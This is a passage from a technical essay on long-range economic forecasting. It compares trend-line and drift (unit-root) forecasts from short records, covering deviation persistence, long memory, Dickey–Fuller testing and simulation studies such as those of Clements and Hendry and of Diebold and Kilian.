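| Horizon in years | Ordinary trend line alone | Ordinary line plus deviation, using ρ = 0.54 | Ordinary line plus deviation, using ρ = 0.8 | Generalised line plus deviation, using ρ = 0.8 |
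|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.0 |

One year ahead, modelling the deviation reduces the typical error by almost a third, and most of that gain remains even if persistence is seriously underestimated. Five years ahead, the gain is small, and the same underestimate removes most of it. Twenty years ahead, the deviation itself does not help predict the outcome, but knowing its persistence still reduces the error by about 7% because it gives a better estimate of the trend's slope. At this level of persistence, the main reason to model the deviations in a long-range forecast is therefore to improve the estimate of the trend.

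The last column assumes that the forecaster knows the persistence. Falk and Roy measured how much of the gain remains when the persistence has to be estimated. They simulated 5,000 series of 100 observations and compared the mean squared errors of the estimated slopes. With a true persistence of 0.9, generalised least squares reduced this error by 16% using the true value and by 14% using the ordinary, biased estimate.

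Correcting the bias made the slope worse in this case, with a reduction of only 7%. Falk and Roy explain that a higher estimate of ρ magnifies part of the error in the slope, so the corrected version did better only when the true persistence was 0.975 or more. A forecaster may therefore want to use the corrected persistence to predict the deviation and the uncorrected one to fit the line. Falk and Roy's earlier simulation study of forecasts (2005) found no single best way to estimate the whole model. In *Generalised Forecast Averaging in Autoregressions with a Near Unit Root*, Kejriwal and Yu average the forecasts of several models instead of picking one, and fit the trends by generalised least squares.

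### Long memory

In all the models so far, the correlation between two deviations eventually falls by a constant percentage with each extra year between them. In a series with *long memory*, it falls by a smaller and smaller percentage, so slowly that the sum of the correlations over all distances is infinite. The standard model, *fractional integration*, has a memory parameter δ. The series is stationary if δ is below 0.5, and if δ is also positive, the correlation between values k years apart shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(2δ−1).

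With δ = 0.4 and no other source of persistence, the correlation between deviations is still 0.37 after 20 years and 0.31 after 50. With ρ = 0.95, it is 0.36 after 20 years but only 0.08 after 50. Someone who knew the long-memory model and the whole past of the series could remove about 22% of the variance of the deviation fifty years ahead, compared with 0.6% when ρ = 0.95. Stationary deviations can therefore still be useful at horizons where the argument for using the trend alone depends on their having faded.

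Exploiting this takes far more data than most long-range forecasters have. With δ = 0.4, the variance of the sample mean falls in proportion to T^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many observations. The memory parameter, δ, is also hard to estimate. Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, tested several estimators on simulated series with δ = 0.4. A relatively good one had a typical error of 0.20 with 60 observations, 0.10 with 300 and 0.05 with 1,500. When the series had short-run persistence as well, the error with 60 observations rose to 0.34, which makes the estimate nearly worthless because δ usually lies between zero and one.

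Hassler and Pohle therefore proposed setting δ to 0.5 instead of estimating it. In their simulations, this usually gave better forecasts than an ordinary autoregression, and forecasts about as good as or better than those from models with an estimated δ, even though the true value was 0.4. But the benefit depended on the length of the record. The table shows how much larger the mean squared error was, twelve periods ahead, when the forecast was just the average of past values.

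| Observations | Long memory only | Long memory plus short-run persistence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1.5% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| 1,500 | 15.1% | 29.8% |

With 60 observations, the long-memory forecast did at best slightly better than the average. It needed around 300 observations to gain a clear advantage, even though these series had a constant mean. Having to estimate a trend as well makes the problem harder, because a fitted line absorbs the slow swings that distinguish long memory from short.

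Earlier simulations gave conflicting results on whether long-memory models were worth using, and Hassler and Pohle think that errors in estimating δ explain much of the conflict. In their tests on American inflation, the choice of model mattered most in short samples. When they forecast yearly inflation six months ahead from the last 60 monthly figures, the mean squared error was 3.17 for an autoregression and 1.80 with δ fixed at 0.5. With 240 months, the errors were 1.59 and 1.54. Fixing δ in advance thus avoided much of the error that came from estimating an autoregression on a short record, though both methods were more accurate with the longer one.

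A monthly inflation series can reach hundreds of observations within a few decades, but a yearly series of income per person would have to start in the 1720s to have 300.

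## What does it cost to be wrong about whether deviations die out?

A forecaster with twenty observations may have to choose between a trend-stationary and a difference-stationary model without strong evidence for either, so it helps to know how much accuracy they would lose by choosing wrongly. In the simplest case, exact or nearly exact formulas give this loss. They support using the trend line at long horizons, but less strongly than they first appear to, and the ranking can reverse when deviations are persistent.

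### A series that keeps its shocks

In symbols, the random walk with drift is

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + ε_t

Adding up the changes from a starting value y₀ gives

y_t = y₀ + μt + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t)

The first two terms are a straight line, as in a trend-stationary series, but the bracket contains every shock since the start at full strength. If the shocks have variance σ², the gap between the series and the line has variance tσ², which grows without limit. With a typical shock of 3% of income, the typical gap is 13% after 20 years and 30% after 100.

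Box and Jenkins deal with such a series by *differencing* it, replacing each value with its change from the previous value. The changes here are μ + ε_t, which is stationary, so the forecaster can model them with the autoregressive and moving-average terms described above. The forecaster then adds the predicted changes to the last observation to forecast the level. Box and Jenkins called the combined model *integrated* because the level is the sum of the changes, and this is the "I" in ARIMA. If the changes do not look stationary either, the forecaster can difference them again.

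At long horizons the result is the drift forecast, perhaps with a small correction for recent momentum.

### Two meanings of "trend"

In a trend-stationary series, the trend is a fixed function of time. Beveridge and Nelson (1981), in *A New Approach to Decomposition of Economic Time Series*, objected that this makes the long-run path of an economy perfectly predictable. They proposed defining the trend as the forecast of the series in the distant future, adjusted for average growth.

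Their construction starts from Wold's theorem, applied to the yearly changes:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + ε_t + λ₁ε_{t−1} + λ₂ε_{t−2} + …

For a distant date, the forecast approaches a straight line with slope μ. The level of that line today is

τ_t = y_t + (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)ε_t + (λ₂ + λ₃ + …)ε_{t−1} + …

This is today's value plus all the future changes that the forecaster can already predict beyond average growth. Beveridge and Nelson call τ_t the permanent component. Subtracting last year's value from this year's makes all the older shocks cancel:

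τ_t − τ_{t−1} = μ + (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)ε_t

The trend in this sense is always a random walk with drift, whatever the short-run pattern of the changes, because only new information can alter a forecast of the distant future.

The sum 1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + … is the permanent effect of a shock, as a multiple of the shock's initial size. It equals one for a pure random walk, such as a stock price, where the current price is also the trend. If a share φ of an unusual change carries over to the next year, the sum is 1/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, a surprise rise of 1% in income raises the long-run forecast by 2%. Beveridge and Nelson point out that the trend's shocks then have four times the variance of the shocks to the series itself.

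In a trend-stationary series the sum is zero. If the deviations are independent, for instance, each shock raises this year's change and lowers next year's by the same amount, so λ₁ is −1 and the other weights are zero. The forecast of the distant future then stays on the fixed line, and the two meanings of "trend" coincide. Many series could lie in between, with a sum of, say, 0.1 or 0.5, and for these both simple models are approximations.

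Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, compare the two definitions of a trend. A deterministic trend is the forecast of today's value that someone would have made in the infinitely distant past, while Beveridge and Nelson's trend is the forecast made today for the infinitely distant future. Both depend on conjectures about what happens at infinity, which no finite record can verify. Hamilton and colleagues instead use forecasts two years ahead, which they can check against data, but a ministry that needs a figure for fifty years ahead cannot do the same.

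### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose the forecaster knows the model's parameters. In a random walk with drift, the forecast error at horizon h is the sum of the h future shocks, so its variance, hσ², grows in proportion to the horizon. In a trend-stationary series with independent deviations, the error is a single deviation, with variance v at every horizon.

Some economists treated this contrast as an argument for unit roots. A bounded error implies that one could forecast American output for the year 2200 about as confidently as for the year 2000, which few people would believe. Sampson (1991) showed in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* that the argument fails once the forecaster has to estimate the parameters, because the error variance then grows with the square of the horizon in both models.

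The reason is the slope. In the random walk, the average of T changes has variance σ²/T. An error in the slope is multiplied by h, so it adds h²σ²/T to the variance of the forecast error, and the total is

σ²(h + h²/T)

For the trend line, the error in the fitted slope has variance of about 12v/T³ when the deviations are independent. The date forecast lies T/2 + h periods from the middle of the record, and the average level of the line has a further variance of v/T. Adding these to the future deviation gives

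v(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

With T fixed, the h² term eventually dominates both expressions. For the random walk with 20 observations, the error in the estimated slope contributes half of the forecast error variance at a horizon of 20 years and 71% at 50 years.

Koop, Osiewalski and Steel (1992), in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, reached the same result with a Bayesian method, which averages over the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data. They also found that uncertainty about persistence alone can make the variance grow without limit, even if the series has no trend and the forecaster is certain that persistence is below one. The variance levels off only if the forecaster can also rule out a range of values just below one.

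They also show the danger of mixing the two models. If a forecaster imposes a unit root but keeps a time-trend term, the variance grows with the fourth power of the horizon. A trend in the yearly changes adds up to a quadratic curve in the level, so a small error in the trend's coefficient becomes a very large error in the forecast for a distant date.

Errors that grow at the same rate can still differ greatly in size. Suppose the yearly changes have the same variance in both kinds of series. If the deviations in a trend-stationary series are independent with variance v, the variance of its yearly changes is 2v, because each change depends on the difference between two deviations, so σ² = 2v. With 20 observations, the forecast-error variance at a horizon of 40 years is then 50 times as large for the difference-stationary series as for the trend-stationary one, and the ratio approaches 67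 as the horizon grows. Clements and Hendry add that Sampson's result requires a record of fixed length. If the record lengthens with the horizon, however slowly, the errors for the difference-stationary series end up larger by an ever-growing factor.

### Each model on the other's series

Clements and Hendry worked out what happens when a forecaster applies the trend line to a difference-stationary series, or the drift forecast to a trend-stationary one. They did this because comparing each model's forecasts on its own kind of series does not help a forecaster choose between them, since a particular series is at most one of the two kinds.

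Take first a series whose deviations from a line are independent. The drift forecast carries today's deviation forward, and the first and last deviations affect its slope, so its error is

d_{T+h} − d_T − (h/T)(d_T − d₀)

and since the three deviations are independent, the mean squared error is

2v(1 + h/T + h²/T²)

Here d₀ is the deviation of a starting value just before the record, which gives T changes instead of T − 1. If the forecaster knew the true slope, only the 2v term would remain. The drift forecast would then have exactly twice the mean squared error of the trend line at every horizon, because its error would include today's deviation as well as the future one.

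Now suppose that the series is a random walk with drift and the forecaster fits a trend line by least squares. Clements and Hendry's expression for the mean squared error can be arranged as

σ²[(6/5)(h + h²/T) + 2T/15]

The bracket h + h²/T, multiplied by σ², is the mean squared error of the correct drift forecast. The wrong model therefore increases this error by a fifth and, at every horizon h, adds 2Tσ²/15, the variance of the gap between the last observation and the fitted line.

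Estimating the line reduces the forecast error here. A forecaster who knew the true starting value and slope, and extended that line, would have a mean squared error of σ²(T + h), because the random walk may have moved far from the line by date T. With 20 observations and a one-year horizon, that is 21σ², compared with 3.9σ² for the fitted line. The fitted line follows some of the random walk's movement, so it ends closer to the last observation.

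The table gives the results for T = 20, with errors in multiples of v for the trend-stationary series and σ² for the difference-stationary series. Each penalty is the wrong model's mean squared error divided by the right model's.

| Horizon | Trend-stationary series: trend line | Trend-stationary series: drift | Penalty for drift | Difference-stationary series: drift | Difference-stationary series: trend line | Penalty for trend line |
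|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 2.11 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 3.93 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 2.63 | 1.9 | 6.25 | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 6.00 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 50.7 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 4.80 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 120 | 147 | 1.2 |

Clements and Hendry checked the formulas with 10,000 artificial series of each kind, using parameters typical of a long record of British income. They varied the history length from 20 to 200 and the horizon from 1 to 200, and the simulated ratios agreed closely with the theory.

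### Why the penalties cross

Wrongly using the trend line carries a larger proportional penalty than wrongly using the drift forecast at short horizons, and a smaller one at long horizons. The change comes between three and four years ahead with 20 observations, and between twelve and thirteen years ahead with 100.

For next year's value, the starting point matters most. After 20 years, a random walk is likely to be about 1.6 typical shocks away from its fitted line, and the trend-line forecast leaves out this gap. If the series is trend-stationary, the drift forecast wrongly carries the latest deviation forward, but that adds an error of only one ordinary deviation. The random walk's gap also grows with the length of the record. For a random walk with 200 observations, the trend line's mean squared error one year ahead is about 28 times that of the drift forecast.

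The slope matters most in a forecast for a distant date. In a random walk, the average change is the best estimate of the drift, but the least-squares slope has a variance only a fifth larger. In a trend-stationary series with independent deviations, the average change is a much worse estimate because it uses only the first and last values, and the values between them contain a great deal of information about the slope. Its variance is 2v/T², compared with 12v/T³ for least squares, where v is the variance of the deviations and T is the number of observations. At very long horizons, the mean squared error of the drift forecast therefore approaches T/6 times that of the trend line, which is 3.3 times for 20 observations and nearly 17 times for 100. When the series is a random walk, the mean squared error of the trend line approaches only 1.2 times that of the drift forecast, whatever the length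 of the record.

This supports the classical advice to extend the trend line for long-range point forecasts when the forecaster cannot tell whether deviations die out and wants to keep the worst proportional loss small. At a forty-year horizon, the trend line's mean squared error is at most 22% above the best available, compared with 192% for the drift forecast. The typical error is at most 11% larger with the trend line and 71% larger with the drift forecast.

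The support is weaker if the forecaster counts the loss in squared error rather than as a proportion of the best attainable. The trend line's penalty is small at long horizons partly because even the right forecast of a random walk is so poor. Suppose again that yearly changes have the same variance in both cases, with a standard deviation of 3%. The typical errors forty years ahead, as an approximate percentage of income, are then:

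| Kind of series | Trend-line forecast | Drift forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trend-stationary | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Difference-stationary | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Choosing the wrong model adds about three and a half percentage points to the typical error, whichever model is wrong. But an increase from 33 to 36 raises squared error more than an increase from 5 to 8, so wrongly using the trend line adds almost six times as much squared error as the opposite mistake. A forecaster who minimises expected squared error should therefore use the trend line only if the probability of a unit root is below about 15%. This threshold varies little with the horizon, from 13% at one year to 15% at forty.

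The two criteria therefore lead to different choices from the same formulas. Proportional loss favours the trend line at long horizons, while expected squared error favours the drift forecast unless a unit root is unlikely. Which criterion to use depends on what the forecast is for. Someone comparing methods across many series may prefer proportional loss, because otherwise the few least predictable series determine the ranking. Expected squared error better suits a ministry whose costs rise with the square of the error, because a large error costs it the same whether or not it was avoidable.

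### When deviations persist

Independent deviations are also an unfavourable case for the drift forecast. In most economic series a good year tends to follow a good year, so the last deviation is a useful guide to the next few. This persistence also means that the middle of the record contains less information about the slope, so the drift forecast loses less accuracy by discarding it.

The variances can be calculated exactly for any persistence. For a trend-stationary series with 20 observations, the table shows the mean squared error of the drift forecast divided by that of the ordinary trend line. A figure below one means the drift forecast is more accurate, even though its assumption of a unit root is false.

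| Persistence | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 20 | h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 | 3.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The first row differs slightly from Clements and Hendry's penalties because it uses the 19 changes within the record and avoids their approximations. By the third row, the penalty has disappeared. With a persistence of 0.8, as in the running example, the drift forecast is more accurate than the ordinary trend line at every horizon in the table. Its typical error is 12.5% of income at twenty years and 22.8% at fifty, compared with 12.9% and 24.0% for the trend line.

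A longer record restores the trend line's advantage. With the same persistence of 0.8 and a horizon of fifty years, the ratio is 1.3 for 50 observations and 1.7 for 100. The advantage depends on the length of the record relative to the half-life of the deviations. When persistence is 0.8, twenty years is about 6.5 half-lives, which is too short for the middle of the record to make up for the noise in it.

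Modelling the deviations improves only slightly on the drift forecast. In the running example, using the generalised line plus the remaining deviation instead of the drift forecast reduces the typical error by half a percentage point at twenty years and by almost nothing at one year. Even that advantage can easily disappear when the forecaster has to estimate how persistent the deviations are.

Clements and Hendry found the same thing in simulations where the forecaster had to estimate everything. They generated trend-stationary series with persistences of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, keeping the variance of the deviations constant. They compared the drift forecast, which has one parameter, with a trend model that estimated the intercept, slope and persistence. With a persistence of 0.3, the results resembled those for independent deviations, with a smaller penalty for the drift forecast. At 0.9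 and with fewer than 50 observations, the drift forecast was more accurate, even though the trend model had exactly the right form.

They also ran the reverse experiment, using series with a unit root in which 90% of each shock was reversed the following year and the rest was permanent. Such a series stays close to a straight line for a long time. With fewer than 100 observations, the trend line gave more accurate forecasts than the correct difference-stationary model, which had to estimate how much of each shock was reversed.

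In a short record, a slightly wrong model with fewer parameters can forecast better than the true model, because the error from its false assumption can be smaller than the error from estimating one more parameter. For a long-range forecast, the size of the permanent part of a shock therefore matters more than whether it is exactly zero. If deviations fade within a year or so, the trend line is a much better choice than the drift forecast. If they take several years to fade and the record covers only a few decades, the drift forecast is little or no worse.

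### Differencing too often

With a long record, imposing a unit root on a series that does not have one becomes a serious mistake. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) measures the loss in simulations with 300 observations for estimation and horizons of up to 60 periods. The series have no trend, and each follows an autoregression with three lags. Two of the three roots are fixed at 0.5. The third governs how quickly a shock finally dies out and varies across experiments, with a value of one being a unit root.

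One forecaster imposes a unit root by differencing the series, and another estimates all three coefficients freely. The table shows how much the wrong decision increases the root mean squared error, averaged over 1,000 series. The wrong decision is imposing a unit root in the first three rows and not imposing one in the last.

| Third root and decision | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 20 | h = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
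| 0.5, unit root imposed | 5% | 41% | 46% | 55% |
| 0.95, unit root imposed | 1% | 9% | 20% | 46% |
| 0.99, unit root imposed | 0% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 1, unit root left out | 0% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The damage from differencing grows with the horizon because the forecaster keeps extending a deviation that has faded. A 46% increase in the root mean squared error multiplies the mean squared error by 2.1, close to the factor of two that Clements and Hendry derived for known parameters. When the third root is 0.99, however, half of a deviation remains after 69 periods, and treating the deviation as permanent does no harm for about the first 15.

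Failing to impose a true unit root raises forecast error by less than 4% at any horizon. But the second forecaster used a free autoregression rather than a trend line, and had 300 observations, enough to estimate a persistence very close to one accurately. The result therefore does not show that trend lines are safe for random walks. With 20 observations and a fitted trend, the persistence estimate would be biased downward, and the forecast would return to the trend line much too soon.

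If the deviations are independent, differencing also makes each yearly change contain this year's shock minus last year's. An autoregression can reproduce this pattern only roughly, even with many lags. *Forecasting unstable processes* gives this as the reason the differenced model did so badly when its series were clearly stationary. A moving-average term can reproduce the pattern, and it undoes most of the harm from differencing if its estimated coefficient is close to the value that exactly reverses the differencing.

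A second round of differencing is much more dangerous at long horizons. In its simplest form, it treats the latest yearly change as the best forecast of every future change:

y_T + h(y_T − y_{T−1})

This amounts to a drift forecast whose slope comes from a single change. If the series is a random walk with drift, the mean squared error is σ²(h + h²). Twenty years ahead, that is 420σ², compared with 40σ² for a drift estimated from 20 changes. If the series is trend-stationary with independent deviations, the mean squared error at twenty years is 842v, about 350 times that of the trend line. If income grew two percentage points faster than usual in the one year that sets the slope, the twenty-year forecast would be about 40 percentage points higher.

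## Can a short history show which model to use?

A forecaster who knew how quickly deviations fade could use the error formulas to choose between the trend line and the drift forecast, but twenty observations are rarely enough to tell. Economists have tests for this, but with so few observations the tests seldom reject the assumption they start from. Choosing a forecast is still a little easier than identifying the true model, because a false model can sometimes forecast better than the true one.

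### The Dickey–Fuller test

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the standard test for a unit root in 1979. It uses the regression of each value on a constant, the date and the previous value, rearranged to put the yearly change on the left:

y_t − y_{t−1} = α + βt + (ρ − 1)y_{t−1} + ε_t

If the series has a unit root, ρ − 1 is zero and today's level does not help to predict next year's change. If the series returns to a trend line, growth tends to slow after a value above the line, and the coefficient is negative. The test has four steps:

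1. Estimate the regression by ordinary least squares.
2. Divide the estimate of ρ − 1 by its standard error.
3. Compare this ratio with Dickey and Fuller's critical value. For a test that rejects a true unit root 5% of the time, the value is −3.41 in a long record and about −3.6 with 25 observations.
4. If the ratio is below the critical value, reject the unit root and treat the series as trend-stationary. Otherwise, keep the unit root.

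Estimates of persistence tend to be too low, so the ratio averages about −2.2 even when the series has a unit root. A forecaster who used the ordinary critical value of about −1.65 would therefore reject a true unit root about three quarters of the time. If the yearly changes are correlated, the forecaster also adds a few past changes to the regression, which uses up more of a short record.

The *power* of the test is the probability of rejecting a unit root when the series does not have one. With 20 observations, the standard error of the persistence estimate is a little over 0.2, so the test rejects only when the estimate is about 0.25 or less. Tanizaki's average estimates were above that for true persistences of both 0.6 and 0.9, so the test will usually fail to reject a unit root in either case.

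The test's power depends mainly on T(1 − ρ), where T is the number of observations and ρ is the persistence. With twenty years of annual data and a persistence of 0.8, this product is 4, and the test rejects less than 10% of the time. With a hundred years, it is 20, and the test rejects roughly 60% of the time. Switching to monthly data doesn't help because it hardly changes the product.

Failing to reject a unit root is therefore weak evidence that there is one. Hansen and Racine, in *Bootstrap Model Averaging Unit Root Inference*, also note that the classical tests can reject a true unit root at a rate far from the stated 5%. Other tests assume trend-stationarity and look for evidence against it, but Mehmet Caner and Lutz Kilian found large errors in those tests' rejection rates too.

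### Is there a trend at all?

The regression above includes a trend, but a short record may not show clearly that the series has one. In a random walk with drift μ and shocks of standard deviation σ, the drift moves the series by μT over T years, while the accumulated shocks typically move it by σ√T. Their ratio is

μ√T/σ

If growth averages 0.03 a year and yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio of average growth to its standard error is 1.3 after 5 years and 2.7 after 20. It reaches 2, a common threshold for statistical significance, after about 11 years. If growth averaged only 0.01 a year, the ratio would take 100 years to reach 2.

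When the forecaster estimates the ratio from the average change, the estimate has a standard error of about one, however long the record is. A measured ratio of 2.7 is therefore consistent with true values from about 0.7 to 4.7, or growth between 0.8% and 5.2% a year. The forecaster can be fairly confident that income is trending upwards but still know little about how fast.

The ratio also shows when to leave the drift out. Leaving it out adds μ²h² to the mean squared error, while estimating it adds σ²h²/T. A forecast of no growth is therefore more accurate at every horizon when the true ratio is between −1 and 1. With μ = 0.03 and σ = 0.05, the ratio is in that range only for records with one or two yearly changes.

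Chevillon (2004), in *'Weak' trends for inference and forecasting in finite samples*, developed a theory for records in which neither the drift nor the shocks clearly dominate. In standard theory, the drift stays fixed as the record grows, so the trend eventually becomes much larger than the random walk. Chevillon instead makes the drift shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the record, which keeps the relative size of the trend and the random walk constant. This "weak trend" is a mathematical device for approximating a short record, not a description of how economies behave.

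Chevillon reproduces simulations from earlier work with David Hendry in which a forecaster had 25 observations of a random walk with drift and regressed each value on a constant and the previous value. When part of each shock was reversed in the next period, the estimates of persistence were too low, and the intercept, which should have measured steady growth, described a return to a fixed average. In the worst cases, with almost no drift and nearly complete reversal, the average estimate of persistence was around 0.1 instead of 1. Chevillon points out that it is hard to tell from the data whether a trend is weak or strong, because the size of a weak trend cannot be estimated consistently, however long the record grows.

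If the series is trend-stationary, persistent deviations from the trend make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. In the running example, the usual formula gives only half the correct standard error, so a slope that seems to be three standard errors above zero is only one and a half above. Elliott (2020) takes up this problem in *Testing for a trend with persistent errors*. Peter Phillips, who developed much of the theory of unit roots, wrote that "no one really understands trends" (quoted in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing*).

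### Testing first and then forecasting

A test with little power might still pick the better forecast. Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, examined this in a large simulation. They generated series with a straight-line trend and set the growth rate and the size of the shocks to match quarterly American output. Persistence was 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1, the history length ranged from 25 to 1,000 observations, and the horizon from 1 to 100 periods. For each setting they generated 20,000 series and compared three strategies:

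- Always difference the series, which gives the drift forecast.
- Never difference it, and estimate the trend and the persistence together by ordinary least squares. This is the stationary-deviation forecast with every parameter estimated.
- Run the Dickey–Fuller test first, and difference only if it does not reject a unit root.

The table shows which of the first two strategies had the smaller mean squared error.

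| True persistence | Short histories | Long histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always difference, by a wide margin at long horizons | Always difference |
| 0.99 | Always difference, especially at long horizons | Never difference, by a small margin, above about 600 observations |
| 0.97 | Always difference, by a wide margin at long horizons | Never difference, especially at long horizons |
| 0.9 | Always difference | Never difference, with about half the error at long horizons |
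| 0.5 | Never difference | Never difference |

A longer horizon favoured differencing when the history was short and persistence was high, but favoured not differencing when the history was long and persistence was below one.

One reason was that a short record sometimes gives an *explosive* estimate, a persistence above one, which makes a deviation grow in the forecast instead of fading. With an estimate of 1.05, a deviation of 0.10 grows to 1.15 after fifty years, enough to triple income. In most of Diebold and Kilian's explosive cases, the forecast fell towards minus infinity. A few such forecasts dominated the average squared error. When Diebold and Kilian replaced them with drift forecasts, the never-difference strategy became much more accurate in short records, but the pattern in the table did not change.

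At a persistence of 0.5, the penalty for differencing was largest at fairly short histories, and this peak grew with the horizon. Diebold and Kilian had no explanation for the peak, but the formulas of Clements and Hendry produce a similar one. For independent deviations and a horizon of 100, the drift forecast's mean squared error is 3.9 times the trend line's with 25 observations, 5.6 times with 50, 4.7 times with 100 and 2.2 times with 1,000. The ratio peaks because the fitted slope becomes accurate with fewer observations than the average change does. Both slopes are poor when there are very few observations and good when there are very many, at which point the drift forecast is worse only because it carries today's deviation forward.

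Testing first was at least about as accurate as always differencing for nearly all histories and horizons. When persistence was close to one, the test rarely rejected a unit root, so the two strategies usually gave the same forecast. When persistence was 0.5, the test nearly always rejected, which avoided the large loss of accuracy from differencing. Testing first was more accurate than never differencing for a persistence of 1, usually more accurate for 0.99 and about equal for 0.5. It was less accurate in some cases with a persistence of 0.9 or 0.97, where the history was long enough to estimate the trend well but too short for the test to reject.

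For annual data, Diebold and Kilian ran a separate simulation based on 125 years of American output per person, with growth of 1.7% a year and a typical shock of 5%. It covered samples of 40 to 160 observations and horizons of up to 100 years. Testing first beat never differencing across this whole range when persistence was 0.97 or more, but only with up to 70 observations when persistence was 0.9. The two methods tied when persistence was 0.5. They therefore recommended testing first with up to 70 annual observations, and with longer records if the series is probably very persistent.

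This advice covers most of the short records that long-range forecasters use, although the annual simulation did not include records as short as twenty years. In such a record the test seldom rejects, so following the advice usually produces a drift forecast. Diebold and Kilian acknowledge that their advice can seem circular, because it often depends on the persistence, which is unknown. They reply that estimates for most economic series are high and, because of the bias, probably still too low. This helps less when a forecaster has twenty annual observations and an estimate of 0.5, which is close to the average estimate when the true persistence is 0.9.

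### Why the trend line survives this result

Diebold and Kilian's simulations seem to contradict the finding that the trend line is the safer choice at long horizons for limiting the worst proportional loss. When the series was a random walk and the history was short, never differencing did increasingly worse than the drift forecast as the horizon grew, whereas in Clements and Hendry's formulas the trend line's penalty on a random walk falls towards 1.2.

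The two results concern different forecasts. Diebold and Kilian's alternative to differencing estimates both a trend and persistence, ρ, and uses a slope of β/(1 − ρ). When the estimate of ρ is close to one, the division magnifies small errors. With β at 0.0015, an estimated persistence of 0.95 implies growth of 3% a year, and 0.98 implies 7.5%. A bare trend line avoids this problem, and the risk of an explosive persistence estimate, because it takes its slope directly from the data and doesn't estimate persistence. Their results are therefore strong evidence against estimating all the parameters freely from a short record, but not against extending a fitted line.

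No published study seems to compare the bare trend line, the estimated stationary-deviation forecast and the drift forecast on the same short, trending series. Clements and Hendry compared the drift forecast with each of the others in separate experiments, and Inder and Snyder compared a line with and without its deviation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses different models: independent values, a first-order autoregression, a random walk and models by Müller and Watson.

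In the running example, the typical errors of the three forecasts twenty years ahead are within half a percentage point of one another. These calculations hold the persistence ρ fixed, so they leave out the occasional explosive estimate. A forecaster who wants to model the deviation can still avoid explosive estimates by capping the estimated ρ below one.

### Persistence close to one

As the record length T grows, a persistence ρ of, say, 0.95 becomes easy to distinguish from a unit root. Theory that holds ρ fixed as T grows therefore misses how hard the two are to tell apart in a short record. *Near-unit-root* theory holds T(1 − ρ) fixed instead, so ρ approaches one as T grows. Under this assumption, the forecaster can't learn T(1 − ρ) exactly from a record of any length, and the power of a unit-root test never reaches 100%.

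The theory also shows why the horizon matters relative to the record. When ρ is close to one, the share of today's deviation that remains after h years is approximately

exp[−T(1 − ρ) × h/T]

The test can barely distinguish a T(1 − ρ) of 4 from a T(1 − ρ) of 1. At a horizon equal to the whole record, 2% of the deviation remains if the value is 4, and 37% remains if it is 1. With a value of 1, 8% still remains at a horizon two and a half times the length of the record, like the ministry's.

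Stock's *VAR, Error Correction and Pretest Forecasts at Long Horizons* (1996) and Elliott's *Forecasting with Trending Data* (2006) applied this theory to long-horizon forecasts. Stock argued that persistence at or near one can make point forecasts very inaccurate, and that even efficient tests may not solve the problem. He had in mind horizons of about four years and records of 20 to 40 years, so the horizon was at most a fifth of the record.

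Persistence can also be hard to see when it affects only a small part of the series. In *Inference for Noisy Long Run Component Process*, Gourieroux and Jasiak (2020) simulated 400 observations of a slow component with a persistence of 0.99, hidden in unpredictable noise with ten times its variance. The series looked erratic, with no visible trend. Their estimator, designed to separate the two parts, put the slow component's persistence at 0.904, which implies a half-life of 7 periods instead of 69.

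If yearly growth rates behaved like this simulated series, the correlation between one year's growth and the next would be 0.09, but Gourieroux and Jasiak's formula gives a correlation of 0.59 between total growth in one fifty-year period and the next. A forecaster with twenty years of data would probably see no relation between one year's growth and the next, and would treat the average as constant.

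### Does the true model forecast best?

A false model can forecast better than the true one only when the forecaster has to estimate the parameters. Diebold and Kilian stress that finding the true model is then a different task from finding the model that forecasts best.

Estimating parameters can add a lot of forecast error. With an exact unit root, estimating the drift alone adds σ²/T to the mean squared error one year ahead. Estimating an intercept, a trend and a persistence adds about 6σ²/T, according to a result in *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends* (Kejriwal, Nguyen and Yu, 2022). If persistence is slightly below one, the drift forecast is wrong in principle, but its bias adds less error than estimating the extra parameters would.

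Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, compared imposing a unit root with estimating freely. He measured how closely each method's fitted values followed the true one-step forecasts within the record. By that measure, imposing a unit root is better only when T(1 − ρ) is below 8.5. The table expresses this threshold in terms of persistence.

| Observations | Imposing a unit root is better if persistence is above |
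|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.96 |

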